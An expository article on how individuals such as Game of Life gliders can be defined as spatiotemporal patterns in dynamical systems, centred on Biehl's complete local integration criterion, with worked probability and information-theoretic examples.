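# Individuals as spatiotemporal patterns in dynamical systems: information-theoretic criteria and identity over time

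## Patterns in a lawful system and why they are hard to track

A dynamical system consists of a set of possible states and a law that takes the system from one state to the next. In many such systems the law is the same everywhere, yet people who watch the system run see separate things in it, such as drifting spots, whirls, and clumps that hold together as they move. Research on individuals in dynamical systems tries to define these things from the states and the law alone, without relying on an observer to pick them out. Much of this research belongs to artificial life, the field that studies life through models, and usually aims to find out which parts of a system could count as organisms or agents. *Towards chemistries in dynamical systems* (2026) lists quite different approaches, including filters that highlight coherent structures, several methods for identifying individuals, and a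 statistical mechanics of gliders, which are small shapes that travel across a grid.

### The Game of Life and its glider

Most of the examples come from cellular automata. A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each in one of a few states. At each time step, all cells update at once by the same rule, which depends only on the states of the cell and its near neighbours. The best-known cellular automaton is Conway's Game of Life, which first appeared in *Scientific American* in 1970. Its cells are either alive or dead, and each has eight neighbours, the cells that touch it along a side or at a corner. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Otherwise, the cell is dead at the next step (Myreen and Carneiro, 2025, *GOL in GOL in HOL*).

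A random starting grid soon turns into a churning mess, but some shapes behave regularly. A still life, such as a two-by-two block of live cells, does not change. An oscillator passes through a few shapes and returns to the original; the blinker, a row of three live cells that flips between horizontal and vertical, is the simplest. The glider has five live cells. It passes through four shapes and returns to the first, but one cell further along the diagonal:

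```
t=0      t=1      t=2      t=3      t=4
.#..     ....     ....     ....     ....
..#.     #.#.     ..#.     .#..     ..#.
###.     .##.     #.#.     ..##     ...#
....     .#..     .##.     .##.     .###
```

An undisturbed glider therefore travels at a quarter of a cell per step. A cell can affect only its immediate neighbours in one step, so no influence can spread faster than one cell per step. People call this limit c, by analogy with the speed of light, and write the glider's speed as c/4. *Asymmetry, Abstraction, and Autonomy*, a paper on statistical mechanics, uses the Game of Life to illustrate how one can describe what happens on the grid in terms of gliders and blinkers instead of cells.

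That description is convenient, but the rule has no term for gliders and applies in the same way to the glider's cells and the empty cells around them. Of the five cells that are alive at the start, only one is alive after four steps, and after eight steps the glider's live cells are all new ones. This raises the questions of what makes a group of cells at one moment a single thing, and what makes a group of cells at a later moment the same thing. *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, Biehl's doctoral thesis (University of Hertfordshire, 2018), treats these as the spatial and temporal sides of one problem of identity. Biehl says the problem matters because we can credit something with a sequence of actions and perceptions only if we can first say that the same thing acted and perceived throughout.

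### Trajectories, patterns and time slices

The formal work begins by giving every cell at every time step a variable of its own. The cell in row 3, column 5 at time 0 and the same cell at time 1 are two variables. Arrows run from each variable to those that depend directly on it, and with each variable goes a mechanism, a table of probabilities for its values given the values of its parents (the variables whose arrows point to it). If the arrows never form a loop, the whole is a Bayesian network, and the probability of any complete assignment of values is the product of the mechanisms:

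$$p(x_V) = \prod_{i \in V} p_i(x_i \mid x_{\mathrm{pa}(i)})$$

Here $V$ is the set of all variables and $\mathrm{pa}(i)$ is the set of parents of variable $i$. For variables without parents, the factor is a starting probability.

A multivariate Markov chain is a Bayesian network with several variables at each time step, in which the whole state at one step depends on the past only through the state one step before. The Game of Life is a simple example. Each cell's parents are itself and its eight neighbours one step earlier, and its mechanism assigns probability 1 to the value given by the rule, so only the starting grid can be random. Biehl uses finite chains of this kind because they include cellular automata and can also approximate systems of moving particles or reacting chemicals.

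A trajectory is one complete history of the system, with the value of every cell at every time step. A spatiotemporal pattern fixes the values of only some cells at some times, and it occurs in a trajectory if the trajectory has the same values in those cells at those times. The part of a pattern at one time step is a time slice. Different time slices may cover different cells, so a pattern can follow a glider across the grid. A cell that the pattern leaves out can be alive or dead, so if the empty margin around a glider matters to its being a glider, the pattern has to include the margin and fix its cells as dead.

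A pattern can join conditions with "and" but not with "or", so "both cells are alive" is a pattern but "the two cells agree" is not. Two binary variables have four joint values and therefore sixteen sets of joint values, of which patterns can pick out only nine. Biehl accepts this limit deliberately because he wants structures that one can find by inspecting a single history, and a disjunction such as "both alive or both dead" groups histories whose contents contradict each other.

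### The probability of a pattern

In a deterministic system each starting state leads to exactly one trajectory. If all starting states are equally likely, one can therefore find the probability of a pattern by counting the starting states that lead to it and dividing by the number of all starting states:

$$p(x_A) = \frac{N(x_A)}{\text{number of initial states}}$$

where $x_A$ is the pattern and $N(x_A)$ the count. A grid of sixteen cells has $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ starting states, so every pattern probability on it is a multiple of 1/65,536.

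The simplest pattern that involves the rule is a single cell being alive at time 1. This depends only on that cell and its eight neighbours at time 0, which have $2^9 = 512$ equally likely arrangements. If the cell is alive at time 0, it needs two or three live neighbours to survive. There are 28 ways to choose two neighbours out of eight and 56 ways to choose three, which makes 84 arrangements. If the cell is dead, it needs exactly three live neighbours, which adds another 56. The cell is therefore alive at time 1 in 140 of the 512 arrangements, a probability of about 0.27, so one step of the rule reduces the expected fraction of live cells from a half to about a quarter.

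Longer patterns work the same way. A pattern that fixes all nine cells at time 0 has probability 1/512. If it also fixes the central cell at time 1 to the value that the rule gives, the probability is still 1/512, because fixing the tenth cell excludes no further starting states. With the other value, the probability is zero.

These numbers depend on the starting distribution as well as the law. If each cell starts alive with probability one tenth instead of one half, the chance that a given cell is alive after one step falls from 0.27 to about 0.05. Any criterion for individuals that rests on pattern probabilities therefore also depends on the choice of starting distribution. A uniform distribution gives every possible history a nonzero probability, which is a reason to prefer it for exploring a system, but does not prove that it is the right one.

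### Mutual information, averaged and local

Information theory measures in bits how much an event narrows things down: an event with probability $p$ carries $-\log_2 p$ bits. A fair coin's landing heads carries one bit, a particular arrangement of nine random cells carries nine, and a cell's being alive at time 1 carries 1.87. The same scale can express how strongly two things go together. For two particular values $x$ and $y$, the local mutual information is

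$$\log_2 \frac{p(x, y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

The numerator is the probability that both occur, and the denominator is what that probability would be if the two were independent. The result is positive when each value makes the other more likely, zero when they are independent, and negative when each makes the other less likely. The ordinary mutual information of two variables is the average of the local values, weighted by how often each case occurs, and is never negative.

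How far the two can come apart is visible in the example of one cell at time 0 and the same cell at time 1:

| At time 0 | At time 1 | Cases of 512 | Cases if independent | Local mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alive | alive | 84 | 70 | +0.26 bits |
| alive | dead | 172 | 186 | −0.11 bits |
| dead | alive | 56 | 70 | −0.32 bits |
| dead | dead | 200 | 186 | +0.10 bits |

A live cell makes a live cell in the same place one step later 1.2 times as likely, and a dead cell makes it 0.8 times as likely. These effects almost cancel in the weighted average, which is about 0.01 bits. The local values are more useful than the average, which alone would suggest that a cell's state is almost unrelated to its next state.

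The nine parents together completely determine the central cell, and on average they carry 0.85 bits of information about it. The local value is 1.87 bits when that cell is alive and 0.46 bits when it is dead. Live cells are rarer, so an arrangement that guarantees one raises its probability by more.

The local version is the natural choice for a theory of individuals. A glider is a particular arrangement of live and dead cells, and it is absent from most states of the grid. An average over all states describes how the cells behave in general, and the rare occasions when a glider passes through them contribute little to it. Lizier developed the technique of localising such measures to trace where a system stores and transfers information, and Biehl uses it instead to find structures with several parts.

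### Metabolism, motility and counterfactual variation

Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2016), in *Towards information based spatiotemporal patterns as a foundation for agent representation*, use a thought experiment to set out what a definition of such structures has to handle. Suppose we had a model of the whole biosphere, including the radiation that comes in from the sun and goes out again, accurate enough that for suitable starting conditions it produces things that correspond to bacteria, plants and animals. Three features of living things would make it hard to pick out a single bacterium in the model's output and follow it.

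The most familiar difficulty is metabolism. A bacterium takes in molecules and expels others, so we can't track it by following a fixed set of particles. Suppose the model is a list of particles with positions and velocities, and we note which ones belong to the bacterium at one moment. Some time later, some of those particles will be in the surrounding water, and the bacterium will consist partly of others.

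Motility causes the same problem in field models, whose variables are the values of some quantity at each point in space rather than particles. Following a fixed set of variables then means watching a fixed region, which a swimming bacterium will leave. The Game of Life resembles a field model in this respect, since its cells stay in place and only their values change.

Counterfactual variation means that an entity may have other values, occupy other cells or be absent in another trajectory, or history, of the same system. If the continents were in slightly different places, the Earth would presumably still have living things, but in different locations. An animal that walks left in one history might walk right in another, and would from then on be made up of different variables. The matter that forms a bacterium in one history may never belong to any organism in another. Biehl and colleagues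 admit that nobody can prove that our biosphere has such alternative histories. They assume it does, in keeping with how physics models systems, where a law allows many possible starting conditions.

In the thesis Biehl recasts the three demands in terms that do not depend on biology:

- *Compositionality*: an entity can have several parts, spread over space, over time or over both. A glider is never just one cell, and it lasts for more than one step.
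- *Degree of freedom traversal*: an entity can occupy different variables at different times and remain the same entity. ("Degree of freedom" is the physicist's term for one of the quantities that together make up a system's state; in a cellular automaton it is a cell.) Metabolism and motility are both cases of this, the one in particle models and the other in field models.
- *Counterfactual variation in value*: the entities in two trajectories occupy exactly the same cells at the same times but have different values there.
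- *Counterfactual variation in extent*: the entities in two trajectories occupy different cells, or one trajectory has an entity where the other has none.

Extent varies with the starting grid, since the same glider started two cells to the right occupies different cells, and an empty grid contains no glider. To illustrate variation in value, Biehl uses Randall Beer's account of the glider, which counts the surrounding layer of dead cells as part of it. On this account, two of the glider's shapes, taken at a single moment, cover exactly the same cells and differ only in the middle cell and the one below it, which have swapped values.

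### The non-preclusion argument

Why should a definition of entities have to respect these features? Biehl's answer, which he calls the non-preclusion argument, runs as follows.

1. Every agent is an entity. In his working definition an agent is a distinguished entity, inside a larger system, that perceives, acts and has goals, so whatever qualifies as an agent must already be among the entities.
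2. Some known agent has a certain property.
3. A proposed definition makes it impossible for any entity to have that property.

The definition therefore leaves out at least one agent, so we should reject it. Similarly, if a green agent exists, a definition on which all entities are blue is wrong. A definition must allow for any property that some agent has, but it need not require every entity to have it. Some agents swim, but requiring every entity to swim would exclude most of what we want to keep, and enough such requirements might exclude everything.

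One proposal is that an individual is a set of variables. In its crudest form, the set contains the same cells at every time step. This works for a still block but not for a glider, which moves off the chosen cells within a few steps. The crude version therefore does not allow for degree of freedom traversal.

Since each cell has a separate variable at each time step, a better version of the set can contain some cells at time 0, their neighbours to the lower right at time 4, and so on down the diagonal. This set has many parts, moves across the grid, and satisfies the first two demands. Krakauer and colleagues took this approach in the formal measures of individuality they proposed in 2014, which determine anew at each time step which variables belong to the individual.

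The timetable cannot handle counterfactual variation because it lists the same cells in every trajectory, and only their values differ. If the Game of Life starts from a grid with one glider heading towards the lower right, the timetable may fit the glider perfectly. If the glider heads towards the upper left instead, the timetable still lists the cells on the lower right, which are now empty, and misses the glider. If the grid starts empty, the timetable still lists an individual, though every cell is dead. Biehl and colleagues point out that this problem comes from averaging, because a method that decides which variables belong together by a measure averaged over all states must return one answer for all trajectories.

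A spatiotemporal pattern avoids this problem because it includes the variables' values. The first glider's pattern occurs in the first history but not in the others, and the second glider is a different pattern with its own cells. Biehl does allow a set of variables to be treated as one individual with changing states in the special case where every combination of values the set can take is itself an entity. The usual models of an agent coupled to its environment assume that this is the case.

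The argument is valid, so its strength depends on the evidence for premise 2. For gliders the evidence is beyond dispute, but nobody claims that a glider is an agent, and Biehl hesitates to call it life-like. He adds more life-like examples, such as spots in simulated chemical reactions that move about as they react, and cell-like clusters that particles join and leave. We can observe that real organisms change their material, but we cannot observe counterfactual variation because we see only one history, so Biehl argues for it from symmetry. If two identical aquariums contain two different fish, the laws of physics allow either fish to be where the other is, in the other tank. This is persuasive, though it relies on what the laws allow, and he presents the whole argument as a heuristic, not a derivation. He also says a definition should allow for birth, death, growth and replication, but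 leaves these for other work.

### Whether a change of coordinates could help

Biehl and colleagues argue against tracking an organism through a fixed set of degrees of freedom. They know of no coordinate transformation that would make this possible, but they cannot rule one out. The possibility matters because what counts as "this cell" or "that particle" depends on how we chose to describe the system.

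If we renumber the cells of the Game of Life so that the numbering moves one cell to the lower right every four steps, a glider heading that way returns to the same cell numbers every four steps. Measured over those intervals, it stands still, so its apparent change of cells was an effect of the original numbering. But under the new numbering, every stationary block drifts, and a glider travelling the opposite way moves at twice its former speed.

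In the thesis, Biehl accepts that renaming the variables can make degree of freedom traversal disappear, but notes that this has a limit. Suppose that two entities occupy the same cell at one time, perhaps in two different trajectories, and that later one is still there while the other has moved on. Any renaming that lets one entity keep its name will make the other change names, so no single renaming works for both. Counterfactual variation creates this situation when a cell can belong to gliders heading in different directions in different histories. A renaming fixed in advance will then fail for one of them.

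A transformation that depends on the state of the system could still give each trajectory its own numbering of the cells. But constructing that numbering would require knowing where the glider is in each history, which is the tracking problem again. Biehl and colleagues make a similar point when they remark that any criterion for refocusing on an agent should be related to the transformation that yields the agent's own coordinates. Their reservation therefore does not undermine the case for patterns, though it does mean that a good criterion should not depend heavily on an arbitrary labelling of the cells.

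### Too many patterns

Patterns meet all the demands, but mainly because there are so many of them. A grid of sixteen cells has 48 variables over three time steps, and a pattern can fix each variable as alive or dead, or leave it out. That makes $3^{48}$ patterns, about $8 \times 10^{22}$, on a grid too small for a glider to have room to move. They include half a glider with half of a distant block, a glider at one time step with an unrelated block at the next, and many patterns that cannot occur under the system's law.

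Biehl calls the set of patterns that a given definition counts as entities its entity set, and the problem of identity becomes the problem of choosing one. One could choose all the patterns, a position close to what philosophers call unrestricted composition, the view that any things together make up a further thing. This is consistent with the non-preclusion argument, since a definition that admits everything precludes nothing. The objection to it rests instead on the conviction that an animal's leg belongs with the rest of the animal in a way that it does not belong with a piece of a nearby tree trunk. If this conviction is right, some relation holds among the parts of the animal that does not hold, or holds only weakly, between the leg and the trunk. In a multivariate Markov chain, the law and the starting distribution together determine every such relation through the probabilities of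 patterns. Biehl's proposal, complete local integration, therefore keeps those patterns whose parts all make one another more probable.

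## Complete local integration: parts that make each other more probable

An arm makes the rest of a body far more probable, because arms rarely exist without one, but it does much less for the probability of a rock nearby. Biehl, Ikegami and Polani (2017), in *Specific and Complete Local Integration of Patterns in Bayesian Networks*, build a test for entities on this difference. Suppose a pattern $x_O$ gives values to a set $O$ of cells at particular times, and $x_b$ is some part of it. The part makes the rest of the pattern more probable if

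$$\frac{p(x_{O\setminus b}\mid x_b)}{p(x_{O\setminus b})} = \frac{p(x_O)}{p(x_b)\,p(x_{O\setminus b})} > 1$$

where $O\setminus b$ is what remains of $O$ without $b$. The second fraction treats the part and the rest alike, so each raises the probability of the other by the same factor. This also holds across time. An earlier time slice may cause a later one and not the reverse, but the later slice is equally good evidence for the earlier one.

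### The definitions

The logarithm of the second fraction is the local mutual information of the two pieces. The same comparison with independence works for any number of pieces. For a partition $\pi$, which divides the pattern into non-overlapping blocks, the specific local integration (SLI) is

$$\mathrm{mi}_\pi(x_O) = \log_2 \frac{p(x_O)}{\prod_{b\in\pi} p(x_b)}$$

The complete local integration (CLI) of the pattern is its smallest SLI over all partitions into two or more blocks:

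$$\iota(x_O) = \min_{\pi}\ \mathrm{mi}_\pi(x_O)$$

Biehl and colleagues call a pattern with positive CLI an ι-entity. They leave out the partition with only one block because its SLI is zero for every pattern. A single cell has no other partition, so they treat it as a trivial case. The logarithm only expresses the result in bits and doesn't affect which patterns qualify.

Complete local integration is often described as every part of a pattern making every other part more probable. The formal condition is slightly weaker, because it compares each part with the rest of the pattern as a whole. Two parts of an ι-entity can be independent of each other as long as the probability of a third part depends on both.

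For a given law and starting distribution, each pattern has a single CLI value, so a pattern that is an ι-entity in one history is an ι-entity in every history where it occurs, whatever surrounds it.

### A cell that keeps its value

The simplest example is a cell that starts as 0 or 1 with equal probability and then keeps its value for three time steps. The pattern "1 at all three steps" has probability 1/2, and so does a 1 at any single step. If we split the pattern into three blocks, the SLI is

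$$\log_2\frac{1/2}{1/2\times 1/2\times 1/2} = \log_2 4 = 2 \text{ bits}$$

If we split it into two blocks, each block still has probability 1/2, and the SLI is $\log_2 2$, or 1 bit. There are no other ways to divide three things, so the CLI is 1 bit.

If a second cell behaves the same way but has no connection with the first, a pattern that covers both cells for all three steps has probability 1/4, the product of the probabilities of its two rows. The SLI for the division into rows is zero, so the CLI is also zero and the pattern is not an ι-entity. This is the desired result, since the two cells are unconnected.

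Biehl and colleagues calculated every ι-entity in this two-cell system. Excluding single cells, each of the four possible histories contains eight ι-entities, four in each row, all with a CLI of 1 bit. In each row, one ι-entity covers all three steps and the other three cover two steps each, including one that covers only the first and last. So a part of an ι-entity can itself be an ι-entity, and an ι-entity can have a gap in time. The criterion therefore gives too many entities if we want one per persisting thing.

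### Why every partition, and why the minimum

Biehl and colleagues consider it arbitrary to test only divisions into two, even though the idea began with one part and the rest. If a pattern's probability is exactly the product of the probabilities of the three blocks that make it up, the pattern looks like three things rather than one.

Including partitions into more than two parts can change the result. Suppose that there are 32 equally likely cases, that each of three cells is alive in 16 of them, that any two are alive together in 7, and that all three are alive in 4. If we cut off one cell from the pattern "all three alive", the SLI is $\log_2(8/7)$, about 0.19 bits, whichever cell we choose, so the pattern passes a test that uses only divisions into two parts. But if we separate all three cells, the SLI is zero, because three independent cells, each alive in half the cases, would also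 all be alive in 4 of the 32. The pattern therefore fails the full test.

Taking the minimum means that a pattern scores high only if its SLI is high for every partition into two or more blocks. An alternative is a weighted average over all partitions, which Ay proposed in 2015 for a related measure. Biehl and colleagues object that this average could be positive even if the SLI is negative for some partitions. An average can also be high when the parts are independent, as the two cells are in their two-cell system. The six values in a history have 203 partitions. Apart from the one with a single block, only the division into two rows has an SLI of zero. The others range from 1 to 4 bits, and the plain average over the 202 partitions with two or more blocks is about 2.6 bits.

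The minimum is a strict criterion, since a single cell that makes no difference to the probability of the rest is enough to bring a large pattern's CLI to zero.

### A birth in the Game of Life

The following example from the Game of Life is small enough to work out by hand. The calculation is simple counting and does not come from Biehl's papers. Each cell of the starting grid is alive or dead with equal probability. The pattern specifies that a particular three of a cell's eight neighbours are alive at time 0 and the other five are dead, and that the cell itself is alive at time 1. It does not specify the cell's own state at time 0.

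The pattern occurs in two of the 512 starting arrangements of the nine cells, because three live neighbours make the centre alive whether or not it was alive before. For a division into two blocks, the SLI is the logarithm of 512 times the count for the whole pattern, divided by the product of the counts for the blocks:

| Part cut off | Arrangements with the part | Arrangements with the rest | SLI |
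|---|---|---|---|
| a live neighbour | 256 | 3 | $\log_2(4/3)$ = 0.415 bits |
| a dead neighbour | 256 | 2 | 1 bit |
| the live centre at time 1 | 140 | 2 | 1.87 bits |

A live neighbour matters least. If we don't know its state, we know of only two live neighbours, and the centre will be alive if either the unknown cell or the centre itself is alive now. The chance of a live centre is therefore 3/4, and knowing that the third neighbour is alive raises it to 1. A dead neighbour matters more, because a fourth live cell in its place would leave the centre dead. Knowing that it is dead raises the chance from 1/2 to 1.

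Nine cells have 21,146 partitions into two or more blocks, but we do not have to check each one. The neighbours are independent at time 0, so the SLI depends only on which of them share a block with the later centre. The SLI equals $-\log_2$ of the probability of a live centre given only those neighbours. With one neighbour unknown, this probability is at most 3/4. With more unknown, it is an average of such cases, so it cannot be higher. The CLI is therefore 0.415 bits, and the pattern is an ι-entity.

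No two of the neighbours make each other more probable. On their own, the eight have an SLI of zero for every partition, and they become dependent only when the pattern includes the later cell. Biehl notes in his thesis that, in general, a pattern with zero or negative SLI can be part of a larger one whose SLI is positive.

If we add that the centre was dead at time 0, so that the pattern describes a birth in full, the CLI falls to zero. Three live neighbours guarantee a live centre at the next step, so the centre's earlier value is independent of everything else in the pattern. The CLI is also zero for the full pattern of a live cell surviving with two live neighbours, because any one of the dead neighbours could have been alive without changing the outcome.

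A complete description of a birth fails the criterion, while one that leaves out the earlier centre passes. This is because the earlier centre has no bearing on the rest of the pattern, and the criterion is meant to exclude such parts. In a longer pattern the same cell might belong, because it also influences the cells around it. Whether a pattern passes therefore depends heavily on where its outline is drawn. A pattern drawn one cell too wide can fail even if almost all of its parts make each other more probable.

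### How high and how low the values can go

A block occurs whenever the whole pattern does, so its probability is at least that of the whole. If we put the smallest possible value for each block into the definition, we get an upper bound for a partition into $n$ blocks:

$$\mathrm{mi}_\pi(x_O) \le -(n-1)\log_2 p(x_O)$$

The SLI reaches this bound when no block ever occurs without the whole pattern. The cell that keeps its value reaches it, with 1 bit for two blocks and 2 bits for three. The birth pattern has a probability of 1/256, so its SLI could reach 8 bits for two blocks, but the partition with the lowest SLI gives only 0.415 bits.

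Since CLI cannot exceed the SLI of any division into two, it cannot exceed $-\log_2 p(x_O)$. A pattern that occurs in half of all histories can score at most 1 bit, whereas a very rare one can score highly even if its parts often occur separately. Raw values are therefore hard to compare between patterns of different sizes, so Biehl also defines a normalised SLI, which is divided by its upper bound and is at most 1. The constant cell scores 1 for every partition, and the birth pattern scores about 0.05 for its lowest-scoring partition. Normalising can change the ranking but not the sign, because the divisor is positive.

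SLI is negative when the parts make each other less probable. Biehl and colleagues show how to construct such a pattern with any probability below 1 and any number of blocks. In their construction, either the whole pattern occurs or exactly one block differs from it. Suppose at least one of two cells is always alive, and the three possible cases are equally likely. Each cell is alive with probability 2/3. If they were independent, both would be alive with probability 4/9, but the actual probability is 1/3, so the SLI of both being alive is $\log_2(3/4)$, or −0.415 bits.

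They suspect, but have not proved, that this construction gives the lowest possible SLI for a given probability and number of blocks. They also find the result hard to interpret, because independent parts have an SLI of zero, not the lowest value, even though one would expect them to be the opposite of an integrated pattern.

### Excess code length

In coding theory, the best code for events of known probability gives an event of probability $p$ a codeword of $-\log_2 p$ bits. The history of the constant cell takes only 1 bit to encode, because the first value determines the others. Encoding the three steps separately, as if they were unrelated, takes 3 bits. The difference of 2 bits is the SLI for that partition. Biehl and colleagues described SLI in 2016 as the "superfluous length of a codeword".

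A pattern is therefore an ι-entity if every way of dividing it into independently encoded parts makes its codeword longer. The birth pattern takes 8 bits as a whole and at least 8.415 bits in parts. A pattern with negative SLI has a shorter codeword when divided, but on average over all the values that the same cells might take, dividing never shortens the codeword.

This gives the definition a clear interpretation but not yet a justification. Mutual information also solves a known problem, because its maximum for a communication channel is the channel's capacity. Biehl and colleagues acknowledge that they know of no comparable problem that ι-entities solve. Without one, they say, there is a risk that ι-entities are artefacts of a badly conceived approach.

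### Where the measure comes from

SLI is the unaveraged form of multi-information, an existing measure that extends mutual information to more than two variables. Averaging the SLI over every combination of values that a set of cells can take, weighted by how often each combination occurs, gives the multi-information of those cells. Biehl cites 1954 work by McGill for multi-information, and a 1994 paper by Tononi, Sporns and Edelman, who used it to study the complexity of brains.

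The step from the average to single cases follows Lizier's local measures. The methods review *Revealing the Dynamics of Neural Information Processing with Multivariate Information Decomposition* describes the same step for measures of how several variables together provide information about another.

Localising matters because a set of cells can be integrated on average while some of its patterns are not. With only two variables, CLI equals local mutual information. So for a cell of the Game of Life at the random start and one step later, "alive, then alive" and "dead, then dead" are ι-entities, but the two patterns in which the cell changes are not. However, Biehl and colleagues prove that if a pattern is an ι-entity, the multi-information of its cells, which measures their average integration, is positive for every partition.

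The search for the weakest partition comes from integrated information theory, which tries to measure consciousness by how far a physical system forms a unified whole. *Informational structures* (2018) explains that information is integrated if it is available from the whole system but not from its parts. To test this, one tries to reconstruct the information from every possible partition. The partition whose reconstruction comes closest to the original is the minimum information partition. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2023) still tests for irreducibility with what it calls "disintegrating" partitions, but now applies them to the causes and effects that a group of units specifies within the system.

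Integrated information theory divides the causal connections of a system in its state at one time, whereas CLI divides a pattern that may extend over many time steps. Biehl also points out that integrated information theory is meant to find a single main complex in a network inside an agent, such as a brain, whereas he wants to find any number of entities in something more like a universe.

### Bacteria, rocks and soap bubbles

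When Biehl and colleagues first proposed the criterion in 2016, they illustrated it with rocks and bacteria. A rock is well integrated over time, because if there is a rock in one place at one moment, there was usually a rock there just before and will be one just after. It is less well integrated in space, because half a rock is still a rock, and such pieces are common. Half a bacterium is much rarer than a whole one, so a bacterium should be well integrated in space as well as over time.

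To test this with invented numbers, suppose that a particular bacterium and a particular rock, as patterns, each have a probability of one in a billion. If neither half of the bacterium ever occurs without the other, cutting it in two gives an SLI of about 30 bits. If each half of the rock occurs a hundred times as often as the whole rock, the SLI is still about 17 bits, and it would reach zero only if each half occurred over 30,000 times as often as the whole. This suggests that the bacterium and the rock differ in degree, and rocks may well be ι-entities too. That fits the 2016 paper's plan to find persistent objects of all kinds first and then look for the agents among them.

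The intuition is also about kinds of things, whereas the criterion applies to exact arrangements. An arm makes it very likely that some body is attached, but any particular body, specified to the last molecule, remains extremely improbable. A pattern cannot represent "some body or other", which is a disjunction of exact arrangements. CLI can still be positive, because the arm only has to make the exact arrangement of the rest of the body more probable than it would otherwise be, even if both probabilities are tiny.

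This low threshold also creates a difficulty, because an arm and a rock together may count as an ι-entity. Biehl and colleagues concede that an arm may make a rock slightly more probable, since there would probably be no humans in a universe without rocks. If so, dividing the combined pattern into arm and rock gives a small positive SLI.

Their noisy version of the two-cell system is a clear case of this. At each step the pair of cells keeps its joint state with probability 0.97 and jumps to each of the other three joint states with probability 0.01. Both cells therefore flip together in 1 per cent of steps, whereas independent flips at the same rate would coincide in only 0.04 per cent. This slight correlation between the cells is enough to create ι-entities that span both rows. For a history in which nothing changes over two steps, the CLI is about 0.97 bits for one row and 0.014 bits for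 both rows together.

Whether the CLI is above zero is therefore a poor test of whether something is one thing or two, at least in systems where everything is slightly connected to everything else. The size of the CLI is more informative. In the noisy system, the ι-entities that also exist without noise have more than ten times the CLI of the new ones.

The noisy system also provides some support for the approach. Its ι-entities differ from one history to another, and some switch from one row to the other, so the criterion allows for counterfactual variation and degree of freedom traversal, at least in a toy system. However, Biehl and colleagues say their examples are too small to support it sufficiently as a criterion for entities.

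Soap bubbles are perhaps the best everyday example of this kind of integration. Half a bubble exists for a split second at most, while a whole one can last for minutes, so any part of a bubble makes the rest much more probable. Although a bubble is well integrated, hardly anyone would say that it acts or pursues goals. Biehl uses the example to argue that not all entities are agents, so positive CLI could be at most one of several conditions for being an agent.

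### Dependence on the starting distribution

SLI depends on the starting distribution because pattern probabilities do. The effect is moderate in the birth example. If each cell starts alive with probability one tenth instead of one half, the SLI for cutting off a live neighbour rises from 0.415 to 2.4 bits, because a third live neighbour is much less likely. But dead neighbours are now so common that cutting one off gives only 0.15 bits. This becomes the CLI, and because it is positive, the pattern remains an ι-entity.

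In other cases, the starting distribution changes which patterns are ι-entities. Suppose the two constant cells without noise always start with the same value, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The pattern that covers both rows then has probability 1/2, as does each row, and its CLI rises from zero to 1 bit. This makes it an ι-entity, although the cells still do not interact. If a deterministic system always starts from one particular state, every pattern that occurs has probability 1 and an SLI of zero for every partition. Nothing in that system is an ι-entity, not even a glider that crosses the grid exactly as before.

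The objection is therefore sound, because CLI depends on the starting distribution as well as the law. Biehl and colleagues acknowledge this and compare the initial distribution to a boundary condition that one has to choose. If all cells start independently, any association between them must come from the law, which is a good reason to exclude the correlated start in the two-cell example. But assuming independence does not settle how likely each cell should be to start alive, and it is less convincing for a model of something like the biosphere, whose starting conditions were presumably far from random.

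Cells also stay independent only until the rule is first applied. In the Game of Life, the cells of a random grid are independent at time 0, but at time 1 neighbouring cells already depend on some of the same earlier cells, and live cells are rarer. The same arrangement of live and dead cells can therefore have a different CLI at different times, even though the rule never changes.

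## What has been calculated in the Game of Life

When Biehl and colleagues proposed the criterion in 2016, they tried a simplified version of it on the Game of Life. They used a 4 by 4 grid with joined edges, so a shape that leaves on the right comes back on the left. All starting states were equally likely. They looked only at time steps 8, 9 and 10, because earlier steps contain many short-lived patterns that are hard to interpret.

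They calculated SLI only for the finest partition, in which every cell is a separate block, and did not calculate CLI. An ι-entity must have a positive SLI for this partition, but that is not sufficient. The two unconnected constant cells have an SLI of 4 bits, yet their CLI is zero.

| Pattern over steps 8 to 10 | SLI, finest partition |
|---|---|
| Whole grid, blank | 4.9 |
| Whole grid, two highest scores | 81.9 and 85.4 |
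| Whole grid, one trajectory with a moving shape | 55.0 |
| Same trajectory, 14 cells per step, lowest score | 32.5 |
| Same trajectory, 14 cells per step, highest score | 54.4 |
| Starting state shifted by one cell, old choice of cells | 39.8 |
| Starting state shifted by one cell, choice of cells shifted too | 54.4 |

The first experiment compared whole-grid patterns. The blank grid scored far lower than the more eventful ones. Biehl and colleagues regard this as a minimum requirement for taking the measure further. They concede that counting live cells would have given the same result, but note that SLI does not require choosing in advance which state to count.

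In the second experiment, they took a trajectory with a moving shape and searched all 1,728,000 patterns that fix 14 of the 16 cells at each step. The cells in the highest-scoring pattern change from step to step as the shape moves. They take this as evidence that the measure can accommodate metabolism and motility. However, the cells in the lowest-scoring pattern also change, so a change of cells alone doesn't indicate integration.

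The third experiment moved the whole starting state down by one cell. The old choice of cells now scored 39.8, while the choice that moved with the shape still scored 54.4. The second score could not change, because the shift leaves the grid, the rule and the starting distribution the same. The drop to 39.8 shows that the best choice of cells depends on the trajectory, as counterfactual variation requires.

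### What the finest partition measures

These results are weaker than they look. On a grid with joined edges, every cell has the same chance of being alive at a given step. The SLI for the finest partition therefore depends only on the probability of the whole pattern and on how many live and dead cells it contains at each step. Live cells raise the SLI more than dead cells because they are rarer. If two patterns are about equally probable, the one with more live cells has the higher SLI, wherever those cells are.

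The published values fit this closely. The highest and lowest 14-cell patterns differ by 21.9, which is six times 3.65, and a pattern that leaves out two live cells at every step loses six in total. The gap in the third experiment is 14.6, or four times 3.65. If the unit is bits, a difference of 3.65 per live cell means that about 7 per cent of cells are alive at these times. The score of 4.9 then implies that about three quarters of all starting states have died out by step 8, which agrees with the paper's remark that many trajectories end up blank.

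The highest-scoring pattern follows the moving shape because it includes the live cells and leaves out dead ones. Whether the live cells are related to each other has little effect on which pattern scores highest.

The value for the finest partition is also a poor guide to the size of the CLI. Cutting a single cell off a pattern can never give more than the information in that cell, which is about 0.11 bits for a dead cell on this grid. All the patterns in the table contain dead cells, so none of them can have a CLI above about 0.11 bits, even the one that scores 85.4.

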